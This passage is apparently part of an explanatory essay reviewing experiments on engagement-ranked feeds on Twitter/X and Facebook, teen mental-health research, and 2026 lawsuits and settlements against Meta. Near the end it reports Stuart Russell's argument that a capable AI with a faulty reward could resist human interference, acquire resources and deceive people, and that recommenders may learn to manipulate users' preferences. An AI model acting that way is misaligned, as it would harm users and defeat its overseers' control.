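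The Facebook studies asked people about their politics weeks after their feeds had changed. In February 2023, Smitha Milli and colleagues asked Twitter users about individual tweets instead. For *Engagement, User Satisfaction, and the Amplification of Divisive Content on Social Media*, they recruited 806 people whose browsers collected the first ten tweets that Twitter's algorithm would have shown them. The researchers also collected the ten newest tweets from the accounts each person followed. Participants then rated the tweets in random order, without knowing which list each came from.

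Comparing the two lists helps separate the algorithm's effects from those of the user's own choices. Someone who follows angry accounts will see angry tweets in both lists, so any extra anger in the first list comes from the ranking.

The tweets selected by the algorithm expressed more anger, by 0.47 standard deviations overall and 0.75 among political tweets. They were also more partisan and more hostile to the other side, by 0.24 standard deviations each. People said these tweets made them feel worse about their political opponents, by 0.17 standard deviations, and slightly better about their own side.

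Participants also said whether they wanted to see more tweets like each one they were shown. They rated the tweets chosen by Twitter's algorithm slightly higher overall than those in the chronological list, by 0.06 standard deviations, but rated the political tweets it chose 0.18 standard deviations lower than the political tweets in the chronological list.

Milli and colleagues then built a third list from the same tweets. They gave each tweet 1 point if the user wanted more like it, −1 if the user didn't and 0 if the user was indifferent, and kept the ten with the highest scores. This list was less angry and less partisan than Twitter's, but mainly because it dropped tweets from the other side and attacks on the user's own side. Attacks on the user's opponents were about as common as in Twitter's. When the researchers broke ties in favour of tweets without such attacks, hostility fell sharply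 and people didn't see more from their own side. The researchers had only about twenty tweets per person to choose from, half of which Twitter had picked for engagement, so a platform with millions of candidates might do better.

The study is good evidence that engagement ranking raised people's exposure to hostile posts on Twitter in early 2023. It is weaker evidence about polarization, because it measured how people felt immediately after reading tweets, and those feelings may not last. The comparison may also understate the algorithm's influence. People often follow accounts that the algorithm has shown them, so a chronological feed already includes posts from some of those accounts.

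Researchers are still studying this gap between what users do and what they say they want. In *Value misalignment in X's feed algorithm is a reflection of value tensions* (2026), Epstein, Jahanbakhsh and colleagues examined the values expressed in the X feeds of 715 American users and whether the ranking favoured the values those users said they held.

### Turning hostility down, and up

In *Social Media Algorithms Can Shape Affective Polarization via Exposure to Antidemocratic Attitudes*, Piccardi, Saveski and colleagues (2024) used a browser extension to rearrange X's feed on people's own computers as it loaded, which required no permission from the company. *Science* published the study in 2025.

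The extension sent each batch of posts to a server, where a language model picked out the political ones and checked them for eight features. These included hostility towards the other party, support for political violence, opposition to bipartisan cooperation and support for undemocratic practices. A post with at least four of the eight counted as hostile. Before the experiment, about a third of the posts people saw were political and about a tenth were hostile.

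The researchers recruited Democrats and Republicans in July and August 2024, during the presidential campaign, and 1,256 people completed the ten-day study. The extension changed nothing for the first three days. For the next seven, it moved hostile posts far down some participants' feeds and added extra hostile posts to others', while comparison groups kept their normal feeds. Participants rated the other party's supporters before and after on a "feeling thermometer" from 0 (very cold) to 100 (very warm).

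| Change to the feed | Hostile posts seen | Warmth towards the other party | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fewer hostile posts | −91% | +2.1 degrees | 0.2 to 4.1 |
| More hostile posts | +23% | −2.5 degrees | −4.8 to −0.2 |

Piccardi and colleagues note that American partisans took about three years to grow two degrees colder towards each other. That trend is slow, so the comparison makes the effect sound large. The effect came from one week, and nobody knows whether it would have grown with more weeks. It is also unknown whether the effect disappeared soon after the extension was removed, because the final survey took place the day after the experiment ended.

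Both confidence intervals come close to zero, so the true effects could be very small. But the researchers had registered their plan in advance, the effects in the two halves of the study went in opposite directions as predicted, and short surveys inside the feed gave similar results. In those surveys, people also reported less anger and sadness when the extension hid hostile posts and more when it added them, though these differences were no longer significant by the final survey.

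Adding 23% more hostile posts had as large an effect as removing 91% of them, which is a little odd. The samples may be too small to show whether one effect was larger. The added posts may also have had a stronger effect than the average hostile post because they attacked only the side the participant opposed.

These results conflict with the Facebook experiment on like-minded sources less than they seem to. People on X saw an average of 158 posts a day, and removing 91% of the hostile ones took away about 15. The Facebook experiment removed about one uncivil post a day. The two teams defined hostility differently, but the gap is wide enough that the X experiment probably reduced people's exposure to hostility much more. The X experiment also recruited only partisans whose feeds were at least 5% political.

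The experiment shows that hostile posts can make people colder towards the other party, but engagement ranking is to blame only if it selects such posts. Milli and colleagues found that Twitter's algorithm did so in 2023. The evidence from the extension is less clear. Political posts drew more engagement than other posts, but hostile political posts drew no more than milder ones. Hiding the hostile posts didn't significantly reduce how often people liked or reshared posts, or how long they stayed, though a larger study might have detected a small drop.

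### X's own algorithm, switched on and off

*The political effects of X's feed algorithm* (Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues, 2026) tested the ranking that X was using, whereas the extension tested one that researchers had designed. X let people choose between "For you", a ranked feed that includes posts from accounts they don't follow, and "Following", a chronological feed of posts from accounts they do. The team could therefore run a large experiment just by paying people to use one or the other.

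The polling company YouGov recruited active American users in July 2023. About 76% of them had been using the algorithmic feed, which was the default, and 24% had been using the chronological one. The researchers assigned everyone to one of the two feeds at random, whichever they had used before, and surveyed them again about seven weeks later. In total, 4,965 people answered both surveys:

- 580 switched from the chronological feed to the algorithm, and 626 stayed on the chronological feed;
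- 1,841 switched from the algorithm to the chronological feed, and 1,918 stayed on the algorithm.

This amounts to two experiments, one measuring the effect of switching the algorithm on and the other the effect of switching it off. The Facebook study had tested only switching it off. The table gives the results in standard deviations, and positive numbers in the four rows on political views mean more conservative or pro-Russian answers.

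| Outcome | Switching on | Switching off |
|---|---|---|
| Use of X | +0.14 | −0.06 |
| Conservative policy priorities | +0.11 | +0.04 |
| Belief that investigating Trump was unacceptable | +0.08 | 0.00 |
| Pro-Kremlin views on the war in Ukraine | +0.12 | +0.01 |
| All policy and news questions combined | +0.12 | +0.02 |
| Partisanship and affective polarization | 0.00 | 0.00 |

Switching the algorithm on had statistically significant effects in every case except the last, while switching it off had no statistically significant effects. Of those who switched it on, 25.2% called the criminal investigations into Donald Trump unacceptable, compared with 19.6% of those who kept the chronological feed. Those who switched it on were also 7.4 percentage points less likely to have a positive view of Ukraine's president, Volodymyr Zelensky. These shifts seem to come from Republicans and independents,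 while Democrats' views hardly changed.

Gauthier and colleagues also collected the first 100 posts in each feed from several hundred participants. The algorithm raised the share of conservative posts from 14.6% to 17.1% and the share of liberal posts from 32.0% to 33.0%. Posts by political activists became more common, and posts by news organizations fell from 26.7% to 11.3%. The average post in the algorithmic feed had nearly five times as many likes.

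The experiment doesn't show why X's algorithm favoured conservative posts. An engagement formula might have favoured them because they drew more responses, or the company might have favoured them on purpose. Elon Musk had owned the site for more than six months by then, but years before he bought it, a study had found that Twitter's ranking favoured the right.

The evidence that the two effects differ is convincing. It doesn't rest only on one result being significant and the other not, which could happen just because the second was less precise. If switching off were the reverse of switching on, it should have moved the combined measure by about −0.12. The estimate was +0.02, and the published figures imply a margin of error of only about 0.04 either way. Three times as many people took part in this half of the experiment, so a small sample doesn't explain the result.

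### How an effect can survive the removal of its cause

Gauthier and colleagues suggest that the algorithm's influence lasts because people follow the accounts it shows them. After seven weeks, participants who had switched the algorithm on were 0.18 standard deviations more likely to follow conservative activists than those who had left it off. Participants who had switched it off followed similar kinds of accounts to those who had kept it on.

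An invented example shows how this could hide an effect. Ana has always used the chronological feed, and 10 of every 100 posts she sees are by conservative activists. When she switches to the algorithm, it introduces her to more of them and she follows several, so the figure rises to 16. Ben switched to the algorithm two years ago, followed several such accounts, and already sees 16. When researchers move him to the chronological feed, he still sees 16, because he still follows those accounts.

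effect of switching on, for Ana = 16 − 10 = 6

effect of switching off, for Ben = 16 − 16 = 0

The algorithm accounts for six of Ben's 16 posts, but an experiment that only switches it off would find no effect. It would measure what happens when people stop using the algorithm after years of use, but critics of engagement ranking want to know what effect those years had.

The participants' actual feeds fit this explanation. At the end of the study, the researchers checked what people would see in the chronological feed. Among people who had started on that feed, the share of posts from conservative accounts was 9 percentage points higher for those who had spent seven weeks on the algorithmic feed than for those who hadn't. The two groups' chronological feeds had shown no such difference before the experiment.

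This would explain why the Facebook study found no political effect when it removed the ranking. It would also fit two experiments in which people left Facebook altogether, losing both the ranking and the accounts they followed. Leaving reduced political polarization in 2018 and seemed to reduce support for Trump in 2020, though the 2020 result missed the threshold the researchers had set in advance.

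One reason to be cautious about the explanation is that no participant switched the algorithm on and then off again. The researchers infer that its effects last by comparing two different groups of people. A direct test would have moved the 580 participants who switched to the algorithmic feed back to the chronological one and surveyed them a third time.

The people who started on the chronological feed had chosen it, since X's default was the algorithmic feed. They were older, better educated and more interested in news than those who started on the default. Gauthier and colleagues reweighted the two groups to match on such traits and got similar results. But they acknowledge that reweighting can't correct for traits they didn't measure, such as a dislike of being told what to read. Someone with that trait might choose the chronological feed and also react more strongly to losing it.

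Twitter introduced the algorithm in 2016, so many of these people had probably used it before. If following accounts makes the algorithm's influence permanent, their earlier use should already have affected them, and seven more weeks should have added less. But the algorithm of 2023 may have promoted different accounts, or these people may have stopped following the old ones. For many of them, the study probably measured the effect of returning to the algorithm rather than using it for the first time.

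The experiment shows that the algorithm changed both the accounts people followed and their opinions, but not that the first change caused the second. Seven weeks of conservative posts might instead have made people more conservative, which then led them to follow conservative activists. The data on follows also came from fewer than half the participants.

Extending the explanation to Facebook in 2020 is harder still. As Nyhan and colleagues point out, social media feeds typically showed people posts from accounts they already followed. X's algorithm in 2023 filled part of the feed with posts from accounts people didn't follow, so they had many more chances to discover new activists. Facebook did recommend groups and pages, so the same thing could have happened there more slowly. If the feed's influence builds up over years, one might expect a difference between new and long-time users, but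 Nyhan and colleagues looked for one and found none. That is only weak evidence against the idea, because most of the influence may build up within a few years of joining Facebook.

The explanation also doesn't account for the findings on affective polarization, the harm people most often blame on these feeds. Switching X's algorithm on had no more effect on it than switching it off. If the ranked feed had made people lastingly hostile to the other party, people whose algorithm was switched on should have become at least slightly more hostile. Seven weeks may be too short for that, but the hostile posts in the browser-extension study had an effect within one week.

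The null result from Facebook is still good evidence that replacing the ranked feed in late 2020 would not have quickly made Americans less polarized, but it is poor evidence about whether the ranking had changed their opinions in the years before. The X experiment shows that ranking can change some opinions on X, but it does not show that this happened on Facebook.

### From one user's feed to a whole society

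The evidence about exposure is the strongest. Every experiment that changed the ranking changed what people saw, often by a lot. On both Facebook and Twitter, engagement ranking showed people more hostile or uncivil posts than a chronological feed did. But Facebook's full ranking system also kept out untrustworthy sources. These results contradict the idea that a feed only reflects the accounts its user follows.

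The experiments have found small effects on attitudes, or none. On X, researchers found a shift of 0.12 standard deviations in opinions about current events, enough to move a person from the middle of the population to about the 55th percentile. When researchers targeted hostile posts directly, feelings about the other party changed slightly. They have not found that switching a platform's own ranking on or off changes affective polarization within three months.

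Each experiment, like the companies' own tests, changed too few feeds to affect what parties and publishers posted, so none could measure the effect on society as a whole. The 23,377 people in the experiment on like-minded sources were about one in 10,000 of Facebook's American users. If MSI did most of its damage by leading politicians to attack each other, as the Polish party told Facebook, both the treatment and control groups in the 2020 experiments had already been exposed to the effects for almost three years.

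The findings also arrived late. The Facebook experiments ended in December 2020, and the first papers came out in July 2023, five and a half years after the company adopted MSI. The X experiment ended in September 2023. *Nature* received the paper in December 2024 and published it in February 2026, almost two and a half years after the last survey, even though the outsiders who ran the experiment had not needed permission or internal data from X.

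## 2021 to 2026: teenagers' mental health, internal research and the courts

The experiments on Facebook and X involved adults and focused mostly on politics. Whether social media harms teenagers' mental health is a separate dispute, and the evidence comes from Meta's internal research, academic studies and, since 2026, court trials. Most of this evidence is about whole apps rather than their recommender systems. Whatever its ranking system optimizes for, an app can also hurt teenagers through what classmates post, who messages them or how late notifications arrive.

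### What Instagram's researchers asked teenagers

In September 2021 the Wall Street Journal published *Facebook Knows Instagram Is Toxic for Teen Girls, Company Documents Show*, by Wells, Horwitz and Seetharaman, based on the documents Frances Haugen had copied. An Instagram slide from 2019 read, "We make body image issues worse for one in three teen girls." Another presentation reported that 13% of British and 6% of American teenage users who had had suicidal thoughts traced them to Instagram.

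That October, National Public Radio reported that Instagram had put the question only to girls who had already said they had a problem with body image, an important condition that the slide left out. The result applies only to such girls, who were about 150 out of a few thousand people surveyed. If those 150 were a random sample, the margin of error on "one in three" would be about 7.5 percentage points either way.

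Facebook's head of research, Pratiti Raychoudhury, made several objections in *What Our Research Really Says About Teen Well-Being and Instagram* (2021). Some of the research relied on only 40 teenagers. The slide covered 12 problems, including loneliness and anxiety, and on 11 of them girls who had the problem were more likely to say that Instagram made it better than that it made it worse. About 1% of all the teenagers surveyed said they had had suicidal thoughts that they felt began on Instagram.

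These corrections to the headlines are fair. But the favorable findings Raychoudhury cites have the same weakness as the harmful effects the Journal reported, because both rest on teenagers' own opinions about what caused their feelings. A girl who says Instagram eased her loneliness can't know how lonely she would have been without it.

In one of the leaked documents, from March 2020, Instagram staff did connect harm with the ranking. They warned that the Explore page, where software picks posts from accounts the user doesn't follow, could lead people deep into harmful content. The disclosure delay for that warning was 18 months. Instagram began ranking its main feed in 2016, so the detection delay was about four years, unless an older warning exists.

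In a later internal study, Reuters reported in October 2025, Meta surveyed 1,149 teenagers during the 2023–24 school year and examined a sample of the posts they saw over three months. Posts related to eating disorders made up 10.5% of what Instagram showed the 223 teenagers who often felt bad about their bodies after using it, and 3.3% of what it showed the others. Meta's researchers cautioned that they couldn't tell whether the posts or the bad feelings came first. A girl with an eating disorder may seek out such posts, and a recommender trained on her behaviour will then show her more of them.

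### Project Mercury

In November 2025, Reuters reported on a newly unsealed court filing by US school districts suing Meta and other companies. The filing described a 2020 study called Project Mercury, in which Meta and the research company Nielsen measured what happened when people stopped using Facebook for a week. According to internal documents quoted in the filing, those who stopped reported less depression, anxiety, loneliness and social comparison.

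The lawyers alleged that Meta then cancelled further work and told its staff that bad press about the company had tainted the answers. One researcher disagreed, writing that the study "does show causal impact on social comparison". Another employee compared keeping quiet to the behaviour of tobacco companies.

Meta's spokesman, Andy Stone, said the company ended the project because its method was flawed. He argued that the study found only that people who believed Facebook was bad for them felt better when they stopped using it.

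This is a real problem with such experiments, since people always know whether they have quit, but it is a weak reason to stop doing them. Meta could have asked people beforehand what they expected and checked whether only those who expected to improve did so. Reuters gave no sample size or effect size, so the result is hard to compare with published ones. It remained undisclosed for about five years, until a court case made it public.

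### Quitting Facebook, and getting it for the first time

Academics had already published a similar result by the time Meta ran Project Mercury. Allcott, Braghieri and colleagues paid American adults to deactivate Facebook for four weeks before the 2018 midterm elections, and published the results in *The Welfare Effects of Social Media* (2020). A larger team that included Meta employees ran a similar experiment in 2020 with about 20,000 Facebook users and 16,000 Instagram users, reported in *The Effect of Deactivating Facebook and Instagram on Users' Emotional State* (2025). Some participants deactivated their accounts for six weeks, while the comparison group did so for only the first week.

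Braghieri, Levy and Makarin (2022), in *Social Media and Mental Health*, studied people gaining access instead of losing it. Facebook opened at Harvard in February 2004 and spread from campus to campus over the next two and a half years. The researchers used a national survey of students' health to compare colleges that had just received Facebook with colleges still waiting for it:

effect = change at colleges that got Facebook − change at colleges that didn't yet have it

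Subtracting the second change removes the effects of anything that affected students everywhere, such as a recession. The method can still give a wrong answer if students' mental health was already following a different trend at the colleges that got Facebook early, but the researchers found no sign of that.

| What changed | Who | Effect, in standard deviations |
|---|---|---|
| Facebook arrived on campus, 2004–06 | US college students | Mental health worse by 0.085 |
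| Four weeks without Facebook, 2018 | US adults | Well-being better by 0.09 |
| Six weeks without Facebook rather than one, 2020 | US adults | Emotional state better by 0.060 |
| Six weeks without Instagram rather than one, 2020 | US adults | Emotional state better by 0.041 |

An effect of 0.085 standard deviations moves a person from the middle of the population to about the 53rd percentile. Braghieri and colleagues put it at roughly a fifth of the effect of losing a job. Small shifts can also matter more at the extremes. If 10% of students are ill enough to need treatment and everyone's score worsens by 0.085, that share rises to about 11.6%, assuming the scores follow a bell curve. This is about 16,000 more students in every million.

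None of these studies followed children. The Instagram experiment came closest, and an exploratory analysis suggested that women under 25 accounted for most of its effect. Experiments on individuals could also understate the benefit of a whole school giving up an app. Someone who quits Facebook alone may miss what friends are doing there, while nobody is left out on a campus without Facebook.

The campus study is the best evidence that social media can harm mental health, but it is also evidence that the harm doesn't require engagement ranking. Facebook did not launch its News Feed until September 2006. The students were looking at each other's profiles, and Braghieri and colleagues attribute the effect mainly to unflattering comparisons with others.

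### The researchers who find little

Orben and Przybylski (2019), in *The Association Between Adolescent Well-Being and Digital Technology Use*, analysed surveys of 355,358 teenagers in the United States and Britain. Such surveys can be analysed in thousands of defensible ways, so the two researchers ran a very large number of analyses and examined the full range of results. Digital technology use had a negative association with well-being, only slightly more negative than that of eating potatoes. It explained at most 0.4% of the variation in well-being, a correlation of about −0.06.

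In *Specification Curve Analysis Shows That Social Media Use Is Linked to Poor Mental Health, Especially Among Girls*, Twenge, Haidt and colleagues (2022) repeated the earlier analysis. They objected that the earlier study had combined boys with girls, and social media with television. For girls' use of social media alone, they found a correlation of about 0.2, or 4% of the variation. That is ten times the share found in the earlier study, though the two studies used overlapping data.

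Neither correlation shows causation, because unhappy teenagers may spend more time online. *Social Media's Enduring Effect on Adolescent Life Satisfaction* (Orben, Dienlin and Przybylski, 2019) followed about 12,000 British adolescents for several years. More social media use predicted very slightly lower satisfaction later, and lower satisfaction predicted very slightly more use.

The experiments are disputed too. Ferguson (2024), in *Do Social Media Experiments Prove a Link With Mental Health*, pooled 27 of them and found an average effect of about 0.09 standard deviations, which he could not distinguish from zero. Haidt and Zach Rausch replied that he had combined short and long breaks from social media. Breaks of a day or so may only make people miss their phones, they argued, while breaks lasting weeks tended to help. Ferguson's average is almost the same as the effects in the table.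 The two sides disagree more about whether the effect is real and big enough to matter than about its size.

Haidt's wider case in *The Anxious Generation* (2024) rests on timing. In federal surveys, the share of Americans aged 12 to 17 who had suffered a major depressive episode in the past year rose from about 8% in 2010 to about 20% in 2021, as smartphones and social media took up more of teenagers' free time. In a review of the book in *Nature*, the psychologist Candice Odgers answered that hundreds of researchers had looked for large effects and had mostly found no effects, or small or mixed ones. The National Academies of Sciences, Engineering, and Medicine had concluded in 2023 that the research did not show that social media changed adolescents' health at the population level.

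The timing fits Instagram's ranking poorly, since the rise in depression was well under way before Instagram gave up its chronological feed in 2016. (Facebook and YouTube were already ranking by then.)

Averages may also hide opposite effects on different teenagers. *The Effect of Social Media on Well-Being Differs From Adolescent to Adolescent* (Beyens et al., 2020) surveyed 63 Dutch teenagers several times a day for a week. After browsing social media, 46% tended to feel better, 10% tended to feel worse and 44% felt no different. The sample is tiny, but if the pattern is general, an average effect near zero could still mean harm to one teenager in ten.

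No published experiment has measured how changing only the ranking objective affects teenagers' mental health. The closest is Facebook's 2018 survey comparing the MSI ranking with the old one, but it was not a study of teenagers.

### The first Los Angeles verdict

In March 2026, a Los Angeles jury found Meta and YouTube negligent and awarded $6 million to a 20-year-old woman known in court as K.G.M., according to Insurance Journal's *Meta Agrees to Pay Up to $18 Billion Over Social Media Claims* (2026). She said that more than a decade of nonstop use of sites including Instagram and YouTube had given her anxiety, depression and body dysmorphia, a distressing preoccupation with flaws in one's appearance. Snap and TikTok had settled with her before the trial.

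On June 9, a judge refused to overturn the verdict, according to MediaPost's *Judge Rejects Meta And Google Bid To Overturn 'Addiction' Verdict* (2026). The ruling doesn't prevent the companies from appealing.

A civil jury needs to find only that the plaintiff's account is more likely true than not. In California, the defendant's conduct must have been a substantial factor in the harm, but it need not have been the only cause. Jurors who thought there was a 55% chance that the plaintiff's account was true would be right to find for the plaintiff. A medical journal's editors would expect far stronger evidence before accepting a causal claim about teenagers in general.

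The lawyers and the court also chose her case from thousands as a bellwether, or test case, so it wasn't picked at random. Researchers couldn't work out from even a series of such verdicts what share of teenagers the apps had harmed. The verdict is consistent with the studies that found small average effects, because apps can severely harm a few users even when the average effect is small.

Lawsuits add more to public knowledge through discovery, in which each side must hand over relevant documents, and through sworn testimony. Project Mercury became public this way. The privacy group EPIC wrote that the states' later case against Meta relied heavily on internal research obtained in discovery. Lawyers suing a company choose which documents to quote, as a whistleblower does, but the company's lawyers can show the jury the rest of the record.

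### Ranking, scrolling and notifications

The plaintiffs in these cases blame several features. Infinite scroll loads more posts whenever the user nears the bottom of the page. Autoplay starts the next video without a click. Notifications bring back people who have put the phone down. All three would work with a chronological feed, and a company could remove them without changing its ranking objective.

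*Miyares Joins 41 Attorney's General in Legal Action Against Meta* (The Roanoke Star, 2023) lists many allegations by the states, including that algorithms push users down "rabbit holes" to maximize engagement. K.G.M.'s award was for harm from the services as she had used them, so it doesn't show how much of the harm was due to the watch-time ranking that YouTube adopted in 2012, or to any other ranking.

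The distinction also matters in law. Section 230, the federal law that protects websites from liability for what their users post, has defeated many suits against platforms. The Los Angeles plaintiffs got past it by suing over design. In Techdirt's *Everyone Cheering The Social Media Addiction Verdicts Against Meta* (2026), Mike Masnick, who calls Meta "a terrible company", argues that this approach leaves the law's protection almost worthless. He says an Instagram that showed only videos of paint drying would addict no one, even with the same infinite scroll, autoplay and recommendations, so the harm must come from the content. He adds that every website, down to the smallest forum, has to decide how to display content. He also quotes the law professor Eric Goldman, who considers the line between design and publishing decisions "illusory".

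The paint example shows that content is necessary for the harm, but design may be necessary too. If a company shows two groups of teenagers the same videos and turns off autoplay for one group, any difference in sleep between the groups is due to autoplay. A rule about notifications and autoplay would pose little risk to a small forum that has neither.

Masnick's argument is much more persuasive about ranking. Changing a ranking objective changes which posts people see, and choosing what to show is what publishers do. The US Supreme Court said in *Moody v. NetChoice* (2024) that a platform's selection of posts under its own content standards is protected speech. It left open whether the same is true of a feed that responds only to users' behaviour. A federal appeals court held that year, in *Anderson v. TikTok*, that recommendations were TikTok's own speech and so fell outside Section 230.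 Under that reasoning, a company can't use Section 230 to defend its recommendations, but it may be able to claim First Amendment protection for them.

Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers, the judge in charge of the federal cases, ruled differently in November 2023. She held that Section 230 blocked claims that the companies' products were defective because they used algorithms to promote addictive engagement or lacked default limits on time spent. She let claims about other features go ahead, such as weak parental controls and age checks.

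### Two cases in New Mexico

Two New Mexico judgments against Meta concern different conduct, though reports sometimes add them together. In the child-safety case, state investigators posed as children on Facebook and Instagram. They found, among other things, that the platforms showed the supposed children sexually explicit material they hadn't looked for, according to Daily Citizen's *Juries in California, New Mexico Rule Against Meta*. In March 2026, the day before the Los Angeles verdict, a jury ordered Meta to pay $375 million, which implies 75,000 violations at $5,000 each. Meta said it would appeal.

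In August a judge in the same case ruled that Meta had created a "public nuisance", which he likened to pollution, and ordered the company to pay another $567 million to reduce the harm to young people in the state. Fortune (2026) puts the total at roughly $942 million. The judge also ordered limits on young users' time and notifications.

The second case is about privacy and content moderation, and it began with Cambridge Analytica. In September 2026 a jury found that Meta had violated consumer law more than 43 million times, and on October 21 a judge set the penalty at $25 billion, according to The Straits Times' *Meta ordered to pay US$25b to New Mexico*. He calculated that state law would support a penalty of more than $219 billion. International Business Times' *Meta Hit With Record $25 Billion Penalty in New Mexico* reports that Meta's lawyer told the court the jurors had not found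 that any resident saw the misleading statements or was harmed by them. Meta says it will appeal, and the penalty is on hold in the meantime. The penalty is by far the largest sum in this litigation, but it is not evidence about teenagers' mental health.

### The settlement with the states

In October 2023 a group of states sued Meta in federal court, accusing it of designing Facebook and Instagram to encourage compulsive use, misleading the public about the risks and collecting data from children under 13 without their parents' consent. California, Colorado, Kentucky and New Jersey, four of the 29 states in the case, went to trial in Oakland on August 18, 2026. *Meta reaches $17 billion settlement with states in landmark trial* (Ortutay and Chan, 2026) reports that Arturo Béjar, a former engineering director at Meta, testified that the company prioritized profit over safety and earned nothing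 from people who put its apps down. Instagram's chief, Adam Mosseri, defended its record.

Meta settled on August 26, in the second week of the trial, before Mark Zuckerberg had testified. It had calculated that losing could cost as much as $1.4 trillion, a figure legal experts considered unlikely. The deal covers 47 states, the District of Columbia and three territories. Texas made a separate deal, and Florida and New Mexico were the only states that did not join either deal.

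News reports have given the value as $16.7 billion, $17.1 billion, $17.2 billion and $18 billion. They differ because they include different parts:

| Part of the deal | Maximum | Running total |
|---|---|---|
| Claims in the Oakland suit | $16.68 billion | $16.7 billion |
| Privacy claims by six states over Cambridge Analytica | $0.46 billion | $17.1 billion |
| Legal fees | $0.075 billion | $17.2 billion |
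| Texas | About $1 billion | About $18 billion |

These are maximums, payable over ten years. Insurance Journal reports that Meta must pay the states other than Texas $12.19 billion. Meta's own summary, in ESG Dive, gives $12.7 billion, apparently including some of the money for Texas. The summary also lists $5.3 billion that depends on YouTube and TikTok each adopting similar limits and matching half of that sum. The judge doubted that this would happen, since neither company was a party to the case. The $12.7 billion is about $1.3 billion a year, or 0.6% of Meta's 2025 revenue.

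Gonzalez Rogers approved the deal within hours, according to the Daily Journal, though many reports that day described it as awaiting approval. Meta admitted no wrongdoing, so the settlement isn't a finding that its apps harmed anyone. The court came closest to such a finding in June, when Gonzalez Rogers ruled that the claims of deception and harmful design raised factual disputes that needed a trial, which the settlement then ended. Individuals and school districts can still sue, according to JURIST's *Meta agrees to court-enforced limits on teen social media use* (2026).

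Most of the changes concern when and how long teenagers use the apps. Meta must limit teenagers to a combined two hours a day on Facebook and Instagram, block them from midnight to 6 a.m., silence notifications during school hours and hide the number of likes. Parents can lift the time limit and the night block. Meta accepted these default limits although Gonzalez Rogers had ruled in 2023 that a product could not be defective for lacking them.

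Some terms do affect which posts teenagers see. Ortutay and Chan report that Meta must apply age-appropriate controls to bullying and to harmful material about eating disorders and self-harm. The California Attorney General's *Attorney General Bonta Secures Transformative $17 Billion Settlement with Meta* (2026) also lists an optional non-personalized feed for under-18s. Teenagers who don't choose it will keep the personalized feed, and none of the announced terms sets a new objective for that feed.

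The feed must also pause after 15 minutes of continuous use and again at 60 and 90 minutes, according to the Illinois Attorney General's *Attorney General Raoul Announces Bipartisan Settlement with Meta* (2026). Kleinberg and colleagues had suggested such interruptions as a test of whether people are still enjoying a feed. For five years, an independent auditor will assess how well the measures work and publish summaries. If the summaries include how many teenagers leave at each pause, outsiders will have a measurement the companies have never given them.

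### The second Los Angeles trial

By August, people claiming personal injury had filed more than 3,000 suits against Meta, Google, Snap and TikTok, and school districts had filed about 1,300. Only one Los Angeles jury has reached a verdict. R.K.C., the plaintiff in a case due for trial in August, settled with Snap, TikTok and YouTube and dropped the claims against Meta. The first school district chosen for a trial settled with all four companies.

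The next trial was to combine the claims of S.J., aged 16, and K.D.B., aged 18, who blamed autoplay and infinite scroll for compulsive habits that led to depression and eating disorders. TikTok and YouTube settled first. Meta settled with S.J. days before jury selection began in late October and with K.D.B. on October 30. Snap, the last defendant, settled on November 2, two days before opening statements, according to The Straits Times' *Snap settles US social media trial days after Meta* (2026).

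As a result, even basic facts remain unsettled. The Korea Times' *Meta settles with teen in social media depression trial* reports that the two say they started on YouTube as early as age 3 and on the other apps at around 9, while The Straits Times, citing court documents, says they began using the apps at 13 and 15. At trial, lawyers would have questioned them about this under oath. The lawyers would also have questioned Zuckerberg, Mosseri and Snap's chief executive, Evan Spiegel, and shown the jury internal documents. Sources close to Meta said it had settled for business reasons.

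## Whether the delay is evidence about rewards in other AI systems

The plaintiffs in these lawsuits want to know what the feeds did to users. AI safety researchers cite recommenders as an early case of a widely used AI system that optimized the wrong reward. A reward is the number that a training process tries to increase.

Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at the University of California, Berkeley, made this argument to the US Senate in December 2023. In *Written Statement of Stuart Russell* (2023), he calls it the King Midas problem, after the king who wished that everything he touched would turn to gold and got exactly that. He argues that engineers set recommenders to maximize clicks or engagement, and the software learned to "manipulate humans and polarize societies". He describes these algorithms as very simple. A more intelligent system with a badly chosen goal could also resist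 human interference, acquire resources and deceive people.

Russell's statement doesn't discuss how long the harm took to come to light. With the delay included, the argument runs as follows:

1. The ranking objective was a proxy for what people wanted.
2. Optimizing the proxy caused harm.
3. The harm came later than the period over which the company scored the system.
4. The developers therefore did not notice it.
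5. Faults in the rewards of more capable systems may therefore go unnoticed too.

### How well the steps hold

Hardly anyone disputes that engagement was a proxy. YouTube's engineers wrote that they rarely observed whether viewers were satisfied. Myers's *Your 'For You' Algorithm Disagrees with You* describes research on X that measured the gap between what users say they value and what the feed amplifies. But engagement worked well as a proxy for revenue. Brookings' *@elonmusk and @twitter* argues that recommenders built to maximize engagement are very effective at earning money for their owners, possibly at the expense of the public.

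There is good evidence that engagement ranking showed people more hostile posts, but only weak evidence that it damaged teenagers' mental health or drew people into extremism. *Functional Misalignment in Human-AI Interactions on Digital Platforms* (2026) attributes rising mental health problems, polarization and loss of trust to the gap between predictable behaviour, which the software optimizes, and human goals. The paper treats several questions as settled when the experiments leave them open.

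Some of the harm also depended on how people adapted to the software, which inspecting the reward before launch could not have shown. In his essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, Narayanan notes that American politicians learned to be less civil because uncivil posts got more attention.

The timing fits the argument less well. Some effects appeared only after the companies' short tests had ended, but the extra anger on Twitter was present in the first ten tweets of a feed. An engineer could have found it on the first day by measuring anger as well as engagement.

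Facebook's staff saw signs of trouble within months, which contradicts the claim that developers didn't notice. YouTube's staff took longer, but some also raised concerns well before managers made large changes.

The history therefore supports a different conclusion, that developers may suspect a reward is faulty and keep it anyway because they have precise evidence of its benefits but only rough evidence of its harms. It can't show how often faults go completely unnoticed, since nobody can count undiscovered faults.

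### The claim that recommenders learn to change people

A question on the Effective Altruism Forum, *Is there evidence that recommender systems are changing*, quotes a stronger claim from Russell's book *Human Compatible*. He writes that the software learns to change users' preferences, as well as finding items they like to click on, because more predictable users are easier to supply with items that get clicks. He argues that since people with extreme political views tend to be more predictable, the consequences include the resurgence of fascism.

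The questioner accepted that a sufficiently sophisticated system would do this but doubted that existing ones did, because changing people is hard and the gain might be too small to matter compared with the gain from showing them what they already like. The questioner also distinguished changing what people want from giving them information. For example, introducing a chess player to a good chess channel makes their next clicks easier to predict without changing their tastes.

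A recommender's incentive to change people depends partly on how far ahead its training looks. Take an invented user who clicks on 50% of the cookery videos she sees and 40% of the chess videos. Suppose that seeing one chess video would make her keen enough to click on 70% of them from then on. If the site shows her one video a week for ten weeks, the expected number of clicks is:

cookery every week = 10 × 0.5 = 5.0

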